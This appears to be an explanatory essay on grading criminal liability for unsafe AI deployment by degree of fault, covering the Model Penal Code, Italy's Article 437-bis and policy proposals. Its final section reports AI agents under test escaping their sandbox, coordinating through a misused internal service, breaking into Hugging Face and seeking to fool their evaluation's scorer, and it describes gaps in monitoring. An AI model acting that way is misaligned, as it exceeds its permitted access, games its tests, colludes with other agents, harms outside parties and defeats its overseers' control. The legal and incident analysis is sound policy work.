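# Criminal liability for unsafe AI deployment, graded by degree of fault

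## Degrees of fault and the proposal to apply them to AI developers

Criminal liability for unsafe AI deployment is a proposal to punish people who deploy dangerous AI systems without proper care, with penalties that increase with their degree of fault. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and to the people who run or work for them. Deployment means using a system inside or outside the company, so it includes test runs on the developer's own servers as well as public releases. Penalties would range from damages for a careless developer to prison for someone who knowingly breaks a basic safety rule.

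The idea gained ground in the second half of 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The Indian Express reported in *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* that by October Nvidia's chief executive, a White House adviser and a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission had all endorsed the view that AI companies are legally liable when their systems go wrong. Prison for individuals is a much larger step, though legislatures have already taken it in other fields, such as water pollution and banking. Whether the threat of prison would work for AI depends on whether anyone can state the standard of care clearly enough to convict on it, whether investigators can trace a failure to one person, whether the threat makes people more careful, and whether it leads staff to speak up about danger or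 keep quiet.

### The mental elements of the Model Penal Code

To convict someone of a serious crime, the prosecution must normally prove both an act and a state of mind, called the mental element (*mens rea*). According to *Artificial Guilt?*, an article by lawyers in Just Security, the usual reason for requiring the mental element is that punishment can take away people's liberty or even their life, so society mostly reserves it for those who did wrong deliberately.

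The best-known American definitions of the mental element are in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, wrote the Code as a model for state legislatures to copy, so it is not itself law. The drafters wanted legislatures to drop words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* points out, and to use only four defined terms. Many states have adapted the Code to various degrees, according to Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, while federal criminal law has no written equivalent.

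The four terms run from the most blameworthy to the least:

- *Purpose.* The forbidden conduct or result is the person's conscious object.
- *Knowledge.* The person is aware that a fact exists or, where the crime involves a result, that the result is practically certain.
- *Recklessness.* The person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and doing so is a gross deviation from the way a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.
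- *Negligence.* The person should be aware of such a risk and is not, and the failure to see it is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take.

Ashton distinguishes purpose from knowledge with an example from the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales. Someone puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance money. The bomber does not aim to kill the passengers but knows that their deaths are virtually certain. Knowledge gradually becomes recklessness as the harm becomes a risk rather than a certainty. A reckless person sees the risk and goes ahead, while a negligent person never sees it.

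Prosecutors rarely have a confession of what a defendant was thinking, so they use warnings to prove awareness. Just Security compares two American cases. After a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three people, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, arguing that its executives knew of the design flaw and left it in place to save money. The jury acquitted. In California, Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs about 30 times. She ignored advice to muzzle and train them, and admitted she wasn't strong enough to hold them. When the dogs killed a neighbour, a jury convicted her of second-degree murder. That charge required "implied malice", a Californian concept, but the question was much the same as in Ford's case. The state's supreme court held that implied malice requires awareness of endangering another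 person's life. Knoller had received the warnings in person, while awareness at Ford was spread across the company.

The *Model Penal Code* applies the mental element to each part of an offence separately. A developer who skips a required test may know that nobody ran it and still think an accident unlikely. That developer acts knowingly towards the missing test and at most recklessly towards the harm. Proving that someone knew of a missing safety step is far easier than proving that they knew a disaster would follow, so a crime of knowing breach would be much more usable for prosecutors than a crime of knowing harm. However, a statute meant to punish knowing breach could end up requiring knowledge of the harm as well, because section 2.02(4) normally extends a single "knowingly" to every material part of an offence if the statute does not say which parts it governs.

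A person who avoids learning the facts may still be liable. Under section 2.02(7), awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes the opposite. Courts apply a related doctrine, wilful blindness, to people who deliberately avoid learning what would make their conduct criminal. Where a statute names no mental element, section 2.02(3) requires at least recklessness.

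### Gross and ordinary negligence

"Negligence" means something more serious in criminal law than in civil law. In civil law it is a failure to take reasonable care, and it normally leads to damages. According to *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024), the injured person must show that the defendant more likely than not owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused an injury. AI companies are already exposed to such claims, as Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, has pointed out.

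Criminal negligence under the *Model Penal Code* requires more than the ordinary negligence that leads to damages in a civil suit. The risk must be substantial and unjustifiable, and the failure to notice it must be a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. This standard is close to what lawyers elsewhere call gross negligence, which means falling far below the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not the defendant noticed the risk. (Civil courts also use the phrase "gross negligence", which Choi defines more narrowly as a failure to use even slight care.)

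Punishing even gross negligence is contentious, because a person who never noticed a danger did not choose to take the risk. The Code's drafters argued, in a passage quoted in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, that the prospect of punishment gives people a motive to use their faculties and draw on their experience before they act, and so may make them notice more. Still, the drafters thought that negligence should not generally be enough for a crime and that it would often deserve a different sentence.

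Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, ranks below negligence. The Code confines it to minor infractions and to offences where a legislature has plainly chosen it. According to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), the US Supreme Court has also largely limited strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties.

### Harm and danger, people and companies

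A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has done something dangerous, but no one can sue for it. Choi uses this example to show that civil negligence requires an actual injury. Many crimes also require harm. Manslaughter, for example, requires a death, however dangerous the conduct. But an endangerment offence is complete when the danger arises, even if nobody gets hurt. The *Model Penal Code* contains a general endangerment offence in section 211.2, which makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury.

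The choice between these two designs matters a great deal for AI. A harm-based crime does not apply if a developer leaves a dangerous model unguarded and by luck nothing happens, although the same conduct on another day might shut down a hospital. Legislators who fear a catastrophe therefore have a clear reason to punish the danger itself. But the general offence covers only danger of death or physical injury, so they would need a separate offence for a model that might steal data or destroy a bank's records. Danger is also harder to prove than harm, because a prosecutor with no victim has to persuade a jury that the chance of harm was substantial, and there may be little past experience with a new kind of system to support that argument.

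Rules differ on when a company is guilty of a crime committed by its staff. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), which American federal courts apply, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit. The employee need not be senior. Slabe contrasts this with the narrower English rule, under which the offender must be a senior manager who stayed within the powers of the post. For most serious offences, section 2.07 of the *Model Penal Code* similarly requires that the board or a high manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime.

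These rules attribute an employee's guilt to the company. The company's guilt does not normally extend to its chief executive, who must have a guilty mind of their own. American law has an exception. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), as Slabe recounts, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of senior officers without requiring that they had committed the violation or known of it, though an officer could avoid conviction by showing that he had been powerless to prevent it.

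These rules all require a human being who did something wrong at the start. If an AI agent breaks into a computer and no person intended it, there may be no crime to attribute. Prosecutors also cannot easily treat the developer as an accomplice because, as Ashton explains, an accomplice's guilt depends on someone else's crime, and an AI system cannot commit one. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Sarch and Abbott (2019) found the idea of convicting the AI itself coherent in theory but rejected it because it had serious drawbacks and would require radical legal change. They preferred modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps alongside wider civil liability. A graded offence for developers would be such a change. It would define the crime by what a person did or failed to do before the AI acted, such as not running a test or disregarding a warning they had read.

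### The ladder

Together, these distinctions form a scale that pairs each degree of fault with a consequence. The scale uses "basic practice" to mean the minimum safety steps that people in the field expect of any competent frontier developer.

| Degree of fault | The person's conduct | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | Took reasonable care | No punishment; damages only under strict liability |
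| Ordinary negligence | Failed to take reasonable care | Damages, usually at the employer's expense |
| Gross negligence | Fell far below reasonable care, whether or not they noticed the risk | A fine, a bar from the work or, exceptionally, a short sentence |
| Recklessness | Saw a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead | Criminal conviction, with prison possible |
| Knowing breach | Knew that a step of basic practice was missing and went ahead | Criminal conviction, with prison at the upper end |

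A weakness of the highest degree of fault is that it requires knowledge of the breach but not of the harm. Someone who knowingly left out a pointless form would then rank as more at fault than someone who recklessly endangered a power grid. The ranking makes sense only if basic practice is a short list of steps that are always seriously dangerous to omit.

The published advocates each defend part of this scheme, but they differ on who should be liable. The economist Dean Baker focuses on AI companies and the people who run them, and does not discuss engineers. In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, which the progressive news site Common Dreams republished, Baker (2026) called criminal liability the "simplest route" to safer AI. He considered it simpler than new regulation because the laws already exist and state prosecutors could use them without waiting for the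 federal government. The essay compares AI companies to drunk drivers, whom the state jails for knowingly making an accident much more likely. Baker argued that developers who press ahead with testing without proper safeguards should expect the same, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk should understand that they might spend much of the rest of their lives in prison.

The comparison is apt in one way, since drunk driving is an endangerment offence and a driver can go to jail without hitting anyone. But in all the AI disasters Baker imagines, the harm has already happened: a hacked traffic system causes fatal crashes, drug trials are falsified, and a bank's records are scrambled beyond repair. The essay's subtitle uses the term "criminal negligence", but in the text Baker accuses the companies of selling a product they know to be dangerous, which is closer to recklessness. Drunk driving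 is also easy to prosecute largely because the law sets a blood-alcohol limit and police can measure a driver's level, whereas nobody has yet set a numerical limit for AI testing.

In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Giorgos Tsetis (2026), an entrepreneur who has invested in Anthropic and xAI, also proposes holding executives accountable when they release a system they know poses serious risks, underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. These acts are knowing or reckless, and Tsetis says explicitly that not every failure should be punished. Tsetis leaves others to decide whether the accountability should be civil or criminal. A second essay on the same news site, Common Dreams, goes further. *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* proposes that prosecutors test the existing federal hacking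 law against the top officers of AI companies. According to The Indian Express, former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan has claimed that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous or unvetted products. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that under a federal bill now in committee, certain company decision-makers who recklessly violate it could face up to 20 years in prison.

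Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, wants to convict the company, not individuals, through a failure-to-prevent offence. Under such an offence, a company commits a crime if it does not stop a specified harm, but it has a defence if it took reasonable precautions.

The law professor Chinmayi Sharma would require AI engineers to hold licences, as doctors do, and would let injured people sue them for malpractice. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) lists fines, suspension and loss of the licence as penalties, but does not call for prison. Choi also wants the law to examine the people who design and test AI systems instead of the systems' technical features, but through civil suits. Proposals for prison are therefore mostly aimed at executives, while proposals aimed at engineers mostly involve licences and damages. Imprisoning an engineer who knowingly breaches basic practice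 would combine the two approaches, and it needs its own justification.

### What punishment would achieve

Supporters mainly expect the proposal to deter unsafe deployment. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues on economic grounds that a company that must pay for the harm its AI systems do has a reason to find and fix the risks before release. Tsetis thinks paying is not enough, because a company can treat a fine as one more cost, while the executive who made the decision may gain billions from it and risks nothing personally. Tsetis, who ran a food supplement company, recalls that personal liability made managers worry about dangers that weren't on any checklist. This is one businessman's experience, and Baker offers only the general rule that incentives matter. Better evidence has to come from industries where legislators have tried such liability, such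 as British banking.

Criminal liability can also deter too much. The legal scholars Gless, Silverman and Weigend observed that anyone who lets a self-teaching robot loose among people can foresee that it might get out of control, and that this alone may make them liable for negligence. By that reasoning, almost every developer would be at risk of prosecution almost all the time. Because the machines are useful, they argued for limiting criminal liability. Grading penalties by fault, with prison reserved for reckless or knowing conduct, partly addresses their concern.

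Supporters hope the law would give staff a reason to refuse or report unsafe instructions. Sharma describes professional standards as a "shield" for engineers, because someone whose licence depends on doing the safety checks can tell a hurried manager that they are not optional. The threat of prison ought to strengthen that refusal. Tsetis expects a similar effect among executives, who would make sure bad news reached them early if they were personally liable. Both arguments face the objection that the law could also discourage people from recording their concerns. Knowledge raises a person's degree of fault, and an employee who writes down a worry creates evidence that somebody knew, so a cautious lawyer might advise everyone to write less. The rule on high probability and the penalty for gross negligence reduce the advantage of ignorance but do not remove it, since someone who never asked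 is still graded as less at fault than someone who asked and was told.

The remaining argument is equal treatment. Doctors, lawyers, accountants and civil engineers answer personally for their work, and Sharma sees no reason why people who build AI systems, whose expertise is comparable and whose work has stakes as high, should answer only to their employers. But professional status also brings protections. Courts judge doctors by the established customs of their profession, so a bad result does not by itself prove fault. Choi thinks this "customary care" standard may suit AI developers better than ordinary reasonableness, because the field has not settled on its methods. Hospitals also buy malpractice insurance for their doctors, and Sharma expects AI companies to do the same, though insurance cannot cover a prison sentence.

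### One engineer, four states of mind

A hypothetical case illustrates the degrees of fault. An engineer at a frontier developer is about to test a model that everyone on the team knows can hack into computers. The company's safety framework, its published rules for testing models and deciding when it may use them, requires the engineer to first confirm that the test environment is sealed, with no route to the internet, and sign a form saying so. The environment is open, but the engineer signs and starts the model. Slabe notes a similar real case, in which Anthropic traced three intrusions to test environments left unsealed "due to a misunderstanding".

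In one version, the engineer knows that the environment is open and signs anyway. If sealing the environment is basic practice, this is a knowing breach, the highest degree of fault, even if the engineer sincerely expects the model to stay inside. The engineer is probably only reckless about any break-in that follows, because a break-in was likely but not practically certain.

In another version, the engineer suspects that a colleague left a connection open but does not check, which is reckless. The risk is substantial because the model can hack, and hard to justify because a check would have taken a few minutes. If the suspicion was strong enough to amount to awareness of a high probability, section 2.02(7) treats it as knowledge, which puts this engineer in the same category as the engineer who knew. A single message reading "I think the port is still open" may determine which category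 applies.

An engineer who signs the form from habit, without thinking about the seal, is harder to classify. Because the engineer is unaware of the risk, this can only be negligence, but how serious it is depends on the circumstances. A jury could well find a gross deviation from reasonable care if confirming the seal was the engineer's only task that evening and was plainly written on the form. If the seal was one of 60 boxes on a form that the whole team had long treated as a formality, the failure looks more like ordinary negligence, which leads to damages that the employer would normally pay.

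The last engineer runs every check that a competent colleague would run but misses a hidden defect in the network. This engineer has taken reasonable care and so is without fault, the lowest level on the scale. Even if the model causes great damage, the engineer would be liable only under strict liability.

If the model happens not to escape, the engineer who knew and the one who suspected are just as blameworthy as if it had, but a prosecutor could charge them only under an endangerment offence. If it escapes and their conduct is a crime, the company is probably also guilty under the American federal rule, but probably not under the English one, because a test engineer is not a senior manager. An executive who had cut the budget for network checks after reading a warning about them would have to be tried separately, on evidence of what they knew.

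## Italy's crime of failing to secure a high-risk AI system

Italy can already imprison individuals under Article 437-bis of its Criminal Code if they leave out safety measures when they design, train, produce or market a "high-risk" AI system, and the omission endangers life, safety or the security of the state. The article sets one range of sentences for intent and a somewhat lower one for gross negligence. It is the first article of the code to deal only with the safety and oversight of AI, according to *In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a guide on the Italian news site Open.

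Italy's law comes closer than any other in force to the graded liability that reformers want for frontier developers. But "high-risk" is a technical term from the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, and it probably doesn't cover most of what frontier developers do.

### From Law 132/2025 to an offence in force

Italy's Law 132/2025, a general law on AI, took effect on 10 October 2025. Article 24, summarised in Agenda Digitale's *Decreto AI* (2026), gave the government twelve months to write legislation, within limits parliament set, creating offences of failing to adopt or update safety measures. The offences had to cover both intentional and negligent failures, but only those that caused a concrete danger to life, safety or state security. The government also had to take account of how much control the accused really had over the system.

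The cabinet approved a draft on 10 June 2026 and the final text on 4 August. The official gazette published it as Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 in issue 214, on 15 September (NT+ Diritto, *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*, 2026), and it has been in force since 30 September.

At a press conference covered in Key4biz's *Deepfake, sanzioni per le aziende*, Justice Minister Carlo Nordio said the government was acting early because criminal law is not retroactive, so the state cannot punish an abuse made possible by new technology if no statute covered it at the time. For the same reason, prosecutors cannot use Article 437-bis against anything that happened before 30 September 2026.

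The government changed the offence over the summer. The draft set a penalty of two to eight years for endangering public safety or state security. In the final text, that range applies only to state security, and endangering the public carries one to five years, the same as endangering an individual. The draft also treated businesses that use AI the same as those that build it. According to Mondaq's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), a separate paragraph now makes professional users guilty only if they intentionally omit human oversight.

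### The person, the omission and the danger

The offence applies to anyone who works on a high-risk system at one of the listed stages, so an engineer can be liable as well as an executive. The government chose the stages to cover everyone with duties under the AI Act, including importers and distributors, according to its explanatory report on the draft, printed in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). Meta objected to the breadth of "anyone" in a written submission to the Chamber of Deputies, *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act* (2026). The AI Act gives each kind of operator its own duties, and Meta feared that several companies in one group could be prosecuted for the same omission when only one had controlled the system.

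The accused must have failed to adopt one of two kinds of precaution. Technical measures prevent malfunctions or stop someone altering how the system works. Human oversight measures let a person monitor the system, recognise when it is going wrong and, if necessary, override its output or switch it off.

An omission is a crime only if it puts life, safety or state security in danger, which makes this an endangerment offence. Open gives the example of an AI system that controls a city's traffic lights. If its developer leaves out a safeguard and the lights become dangerous, the crime is complete even if no cars collide.

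The lawyer Federica Rinaldini, writing about the draft in *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), called this a crime of concrete danger. The prosecution must show that the omission caused a dangerous situation, so a gap in a company's procedures is not enough. The final text seems to have dropped the word "concrete", since Cyber Security 360's *IA, responsabilità penali e civili* (2026), which paraphrases it closely, refers only to "danger". Courts will probably still require a concrete danger, because Law 132/2025 did not authorise the government to punish anything less.

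A data leak alone would not normally qualify as the Italian crime, however carelessly the developer had built the system. The same is true of the *Model Penal Code*'s endangerment offence.

### Intent, gross negligence and the length of sentences

The draft reduced the sentence for gross negligence by between a sixth and a third, and Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di "addestramento" dei sistemi di Ia* (2026) gives the same reduction for the final text. Sentences for gross negligence therefore range from two-thirds of the minimum for intent to five-sixths of the maximum. The table also includes a separate offence of tampering with a high-risk system, which the government added mainly to cover outsiders.

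| Conduct | Danger to life, personal safety or public safety | Danger to state security |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting safety measures, with intent | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 8 years |
| Omitting safety measures, through gross negligence | 8 months to 4 years 2 months | 1 year 4 months to 6 years 8 months |
| Tampering, with intent | 2 to 6 years | 3 to 10 years |

The maximum ordinary sentence for an intentional omission is only ten months longer than for a grossly negligent one. Italy also punishes gross negligence more harshly than most advocates of graded liability would, since they tend to reserve prison for people who knew of the danger. In practice, Italy may differ less from their approach, because Italian judges can generally suspend sentences of up to two years.

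Recklessness has no row because Italian law has no such category. A person who sees a risk and goes ahead, accepting the harm that may result, acts with a form of intent called *dolo eventuale*, while a person who sees the same risk but trusts that nothing will happen is only negligent. Italian law could therefore treat the reckless developer of the *Model Penal Code* as acting either intentionally or negligently, and the outcome of a trial might depend on whether the developer had accepted the danger or had merely been too optimistic about it.

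It is also unclear whether the accused must intend the danger or only the omission. A developer can leave out a safeguard on purpose and still believe that nobody is in danger. Rinaldini treats the danger as part of the offence, which would normally mean that the accused must have intended or accepted it. The government's report on the draft describes danger as a condition for punishment, and under Article 44 of the Criminal Code such a condition can be met even if the accused did not want it. If courts take the second view, Article 437-bis would punish knowing breach, and an engineer who deliberately skipped a required measure would face up to five years despite sincerely thinking it unnecessary.

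### Factory guards and medical guidelines

The government modelled the new crime on the adjacent article of the criminal code, Article 437, which punishes people who deliberately fail to install equipment meant to prevent accidents at work. Both articles allow the state to step in before anyone is injured. The comparison works less well for proof. An inspector can usually see whether a metal press has its guard, and safety rules have long required one, but competent engineers may disagree about whether a developer has done enough to stop an AI system malfunctioning. Article 437 also requires intent, so it offers no guidance on negligence.

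The government named Article 590-sexies of the Criminal Code, which covers negligence by health workers, as its model for gross negligence in AI. A 2012 decree had excluded health workers' criminal liability for slight negligence (Dolcini and Gatta, 2014, *Addenda di aggiornamento*), and a 2017 law replaced that rule with Article 590-sexies. According to the report published by the Senato della Repubblica, the government wanted to punish only glaring breaches of the duty of care and to avoid criminalising every departure from a technical standard, in a field where standards change quickly and national, European and international ones overlap.

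In AI cases, judges will therefore probably consider how far the accused fell below what a competent colleague would have done and how hard the task was, as they do with doctors. However, the medical rule relies on published guidelines. Article 590-sexies protects a health worker whose lack of skill harms a patient if the worker followed official guidelines that suited the case, or good clinical practice where there were none. Judges can compare a doctor's conduct with those guidelines, but many AI systems have no comparable guidelines yet, and what counts as good practice is disputed.

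### How the company becomes liable

A company can also be liable under Legislative Decree 231/2001, Italy's general law on the responsibility of companies for crimes committed by their people. The decree applies only to a fixed list of crimes, to which the government has now added Article 437-bis.

The prosecution must show that a manager or a subordinate committed the crime at least partly in the company's interest or to its advantage. This is not difficult when the crime is a failure to act. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* lists money saved on safety checks, lower staff costs and an earlier launch as examples of how the company can benefit.

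The fine is between 600 and 1,000 "quotas". The judge sets the value of a quota at between about €258 and €1,549, partly according to the company's wealth, so the fine can range from roughly €155,000 to €1.55 million. The government used the fines for fatal accidents at work as its reference. These sums are small for a frontier developer, and the other penalties could do it more harm. A court can suspend licences, exclude the company from public contracts and subsidies, or forbid it to advertise. It cannot close the business, because the government left out that penalty as disproportionate.

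Under Article 8 of Decree 231, a company may be liable even when nobody can identify the individual who committed the crime. Rinaldini expects this to matter for AI in particular, because so many people inside and outside a company develop, configure and supervise a system that it can be hard to isolate each person's contribution. Prosecutors would still have to show that a crime took place, which is difficult if they cannot say whose state of mind they are describing. But if somebody clearly left out a vital safeguard, the company cannot avoid liability just because its records do not show who did.

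A company can defend itself by proving that it had adopted, and actually applied, a compliance programme suited to preventing such crimes. In this respect the law resembles the failure-to-prevent offence that Slabe proposed. The defence depends heavily on paperwork, and Rinaldini advises companies to document their checks and make each decision traceable. This gives employers a strong reason to want everything in writing, though employees still have a reason to keep their worries off the record.

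### Whether "high-risk" includes frontier models

Article 437-bis applies only to systems that are high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety legislation covers and that an outside body must assess before sale. A system is also high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it has little influence on the final decision, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

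The definition therefore depends on what a system is for, not on how capable or dangerous the underlying technology might be. Open reports the European Commission's examples: an AI system that sets traffic lights is high-risk, but one that analyses the same traffic data to suggest improvements is not. Rinaldini points out that an ordinary manufacturer may be using a high-risk system if it filters job applications with AI.

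The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as the ones behind the best-known chatbots, in a separate chapter. The Italian decree adopts the Act's definitions, in which "general-purpose AI model" and "high-risk system" are different terms. The most natural reading is that a general-purpose model is not high-risk in itself, however powerful it is. It can become part of a high-risk system if somebody builds it into one, and the main duties then normally fall on the business that gave the system its high-risk purpose. For example, a hospital that adapts a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first takes on the legal role of provider.

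The offence can still apply to a frontier developer that sells its own hiring tool or a system for running a power grid, since the developer is then the provider of a high-risk system like any other company. A prosecutor might also argue that a developer who trained a model for a known high-risk customer took part in "training" the customer's system. But the offence does not seem to cover an internal test of a new model's hacking skills, or the release of a general assistant that later helps someone build a weapon. Meta attacked the draft but carefully left open whether it supplied any high-risk systems.

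The government chose this limit to confine criminal law to serious threats to important interests, and using the EU's existing categories meant it didn't have to write its own definition of a dangerous AI system. But those categories fit frontier AI poorly. The article can apply to an Italian engineer who builds software to rank job applicants, if the software endangers someone, but may not apply to one who builds a model capable of breaking into a power station.

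### Liability before the standards are ready

Industry's main complaint is about timing. Meta told parliament in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the AI Act's corresponding duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and that guidelines and codes of conduct did not yet exist. If so, people have risked prison since September 2026 for breaching a standard that will not apply for another fourteen months.

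Meta argued that judges would have to decide after the event whether a developer's measures had been "suitable", without a technical benchmark or a safe harbour (a set of steps that guarantees immunity). It said different judges might reach different conclusions about the same technology, and a defendant could not have known the standard when designing the system. Meta considered this a breach of the principle, found in the Italian constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, that people must be able to foresee what is criminal. It also warned that companies might withhold features from Italy, and that a business operating lawfully in the other 26 member states could face prosecution in Italy. Meta said Denmark was the only other member state with criminal provisions under the AI Act, and that these imposed only fines.

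Meta had an interest in weakening the law, and it overstated parts of its case. It gave the penalty for endangering people as three to ten years, but that range applied only to the most serious form of tampering. It also cited a rule that complying with the AI Act does not exclude liability, but by Meta's own account that rule is in the part of the decree about civil claims. Its main objection is still sound, because a criminal court needs some way to tell a careful developer from a careless one, and the decree does not provide it.

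The government's answer is a threshold of gross negligence, which Rinaldini largely accepts. She argues that even the most diligent developer cannot foresee everything a complex system will do, and that punishing every technical error would amount to strict liability and drive the most cautious companies out of the market. The threshold should spare these companies unless courts interpret gross negligence too broadly, which she regards as a real danger.

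The threshold protects careful people in clear cases. For example, it is obvious even without a European standard that a system controlling traffic lights should have an off switch. The threshold is less useful in borderline cases, where a developer chose one respectable testing method and the prosecution's expert prefers another. It also does not protect a developer accused of intent, who may have deliberately left out a measure because it seemed useless.

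The wording of the offence may offer better protection. It punishes the omission of measures that are both suitable and *previste* ("provided for" or "laid down"). The decree does not list any, so the obvious place to look is the AI Act, particularly as Law 132/2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025) adds no duties beyond it. A defence lawyer could then argue that until the Act's duties apply, there is no laid-down measure for a developer to omit. If courts agree, the offence will have little effect on developers before December 2027. If they decide that general good practice is enough, Meta's objection still applies. Meta proposed punishing only the breach of a specific duty that the AI Act places on the accused, which would have resolved the question, but the final text kept the original phrase.

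An engineer who signs for an unsealed test environment would probably commit no crime under Article 437-bis in any of the four versions of the case, because a general-purpose model under test is not a high-risk system. If the model were being built to run a city's traffic lights, and the open connection put lives in danger, an engineer who knew about the connection would face one to five years in prison. An engineer who only suspected it would face the same sentence if a court found that they had accepted the danger. One who signed from habit would face eight months to four years and two months, but only if the lapse was gross. A careful engineer would not be criminally liable.

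## The Hugging Face intrusion and the two offences proposed after it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own servers reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts developers' AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that pursues a goal by acting on a computer, for example by running code.) Italy's offence would probably not cover a test like this, and no American crime clearly fitted it either. In August, Slabe responded by proposing his failure-to-prevent offence for companies. On 1 October, two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the federal hacking law to people who build or run AI agents.

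### The test and the break-in

OpenAI wanted to measure how well several models could hack, including a powerful research model that it did not intend to release. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a weakness in software to obtain a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of these tasks, and some may have had no solution. Each agent had to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet connection. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards in its public products to see what the models could do without them.

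Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had given them access to an internal service for installing software, and they turned it into a message board where they shared ways of reaching the internet. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

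The agents were looking for information about how ExploitGym was scored. Some had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they wanted to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve their results.

No person told the agents to attack anyone. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined in mainly because they expected the cheating research to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". A few agents refused to take part.

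### Warnings in May, June and July

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. In late May, one team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should have had no access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the software service to exchange messages. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the people on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They closed the holes they had found, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new way out. OpenAI next noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion.

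The tests lacked two safeguards. OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour, but it did not use them here. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though by then it knew what to look for. The tests also lacked the instructions and software controls that surround OpenAI's public models. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's standard setup, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold.

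On the other hand, OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. A defence lawyer would rely heavily on this. Missing an unknown flaw is not negligent in itself, but it may be negligent to depend on one barrier to contain a model that is unusually good at breaking through them.

A prosecutor looking for a reckless individual would probably start with the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. The staff who let the June run continue knew the agents were misbehaving but may have thought the danger was confined to OpenAI's own network. Whoever approved the July restart may have believed the repairs had solved the problem. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the crash on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although the on-call staff had seen it eight days earlier. So the company had the information, but perhaps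 no one person had all of it, as with Ford and the Pinto.

American courts can sometimes overcome this problem when the defendant is a company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, though other courts have been wary of the idea. This reasoning doesn't help prosecutors convict an individual, because a jury must judge that person on what they personally knew.

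The public evidence about these decisions comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and read the agents' transcripts, but they investigated the agents' behaviour, not how the company had handled the incident. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, which is close to admitting negligence, but in the technical report published the same day it wrote "could have".

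### Why the federal hacking law did not fit

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the reports on the incident. He said the result would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

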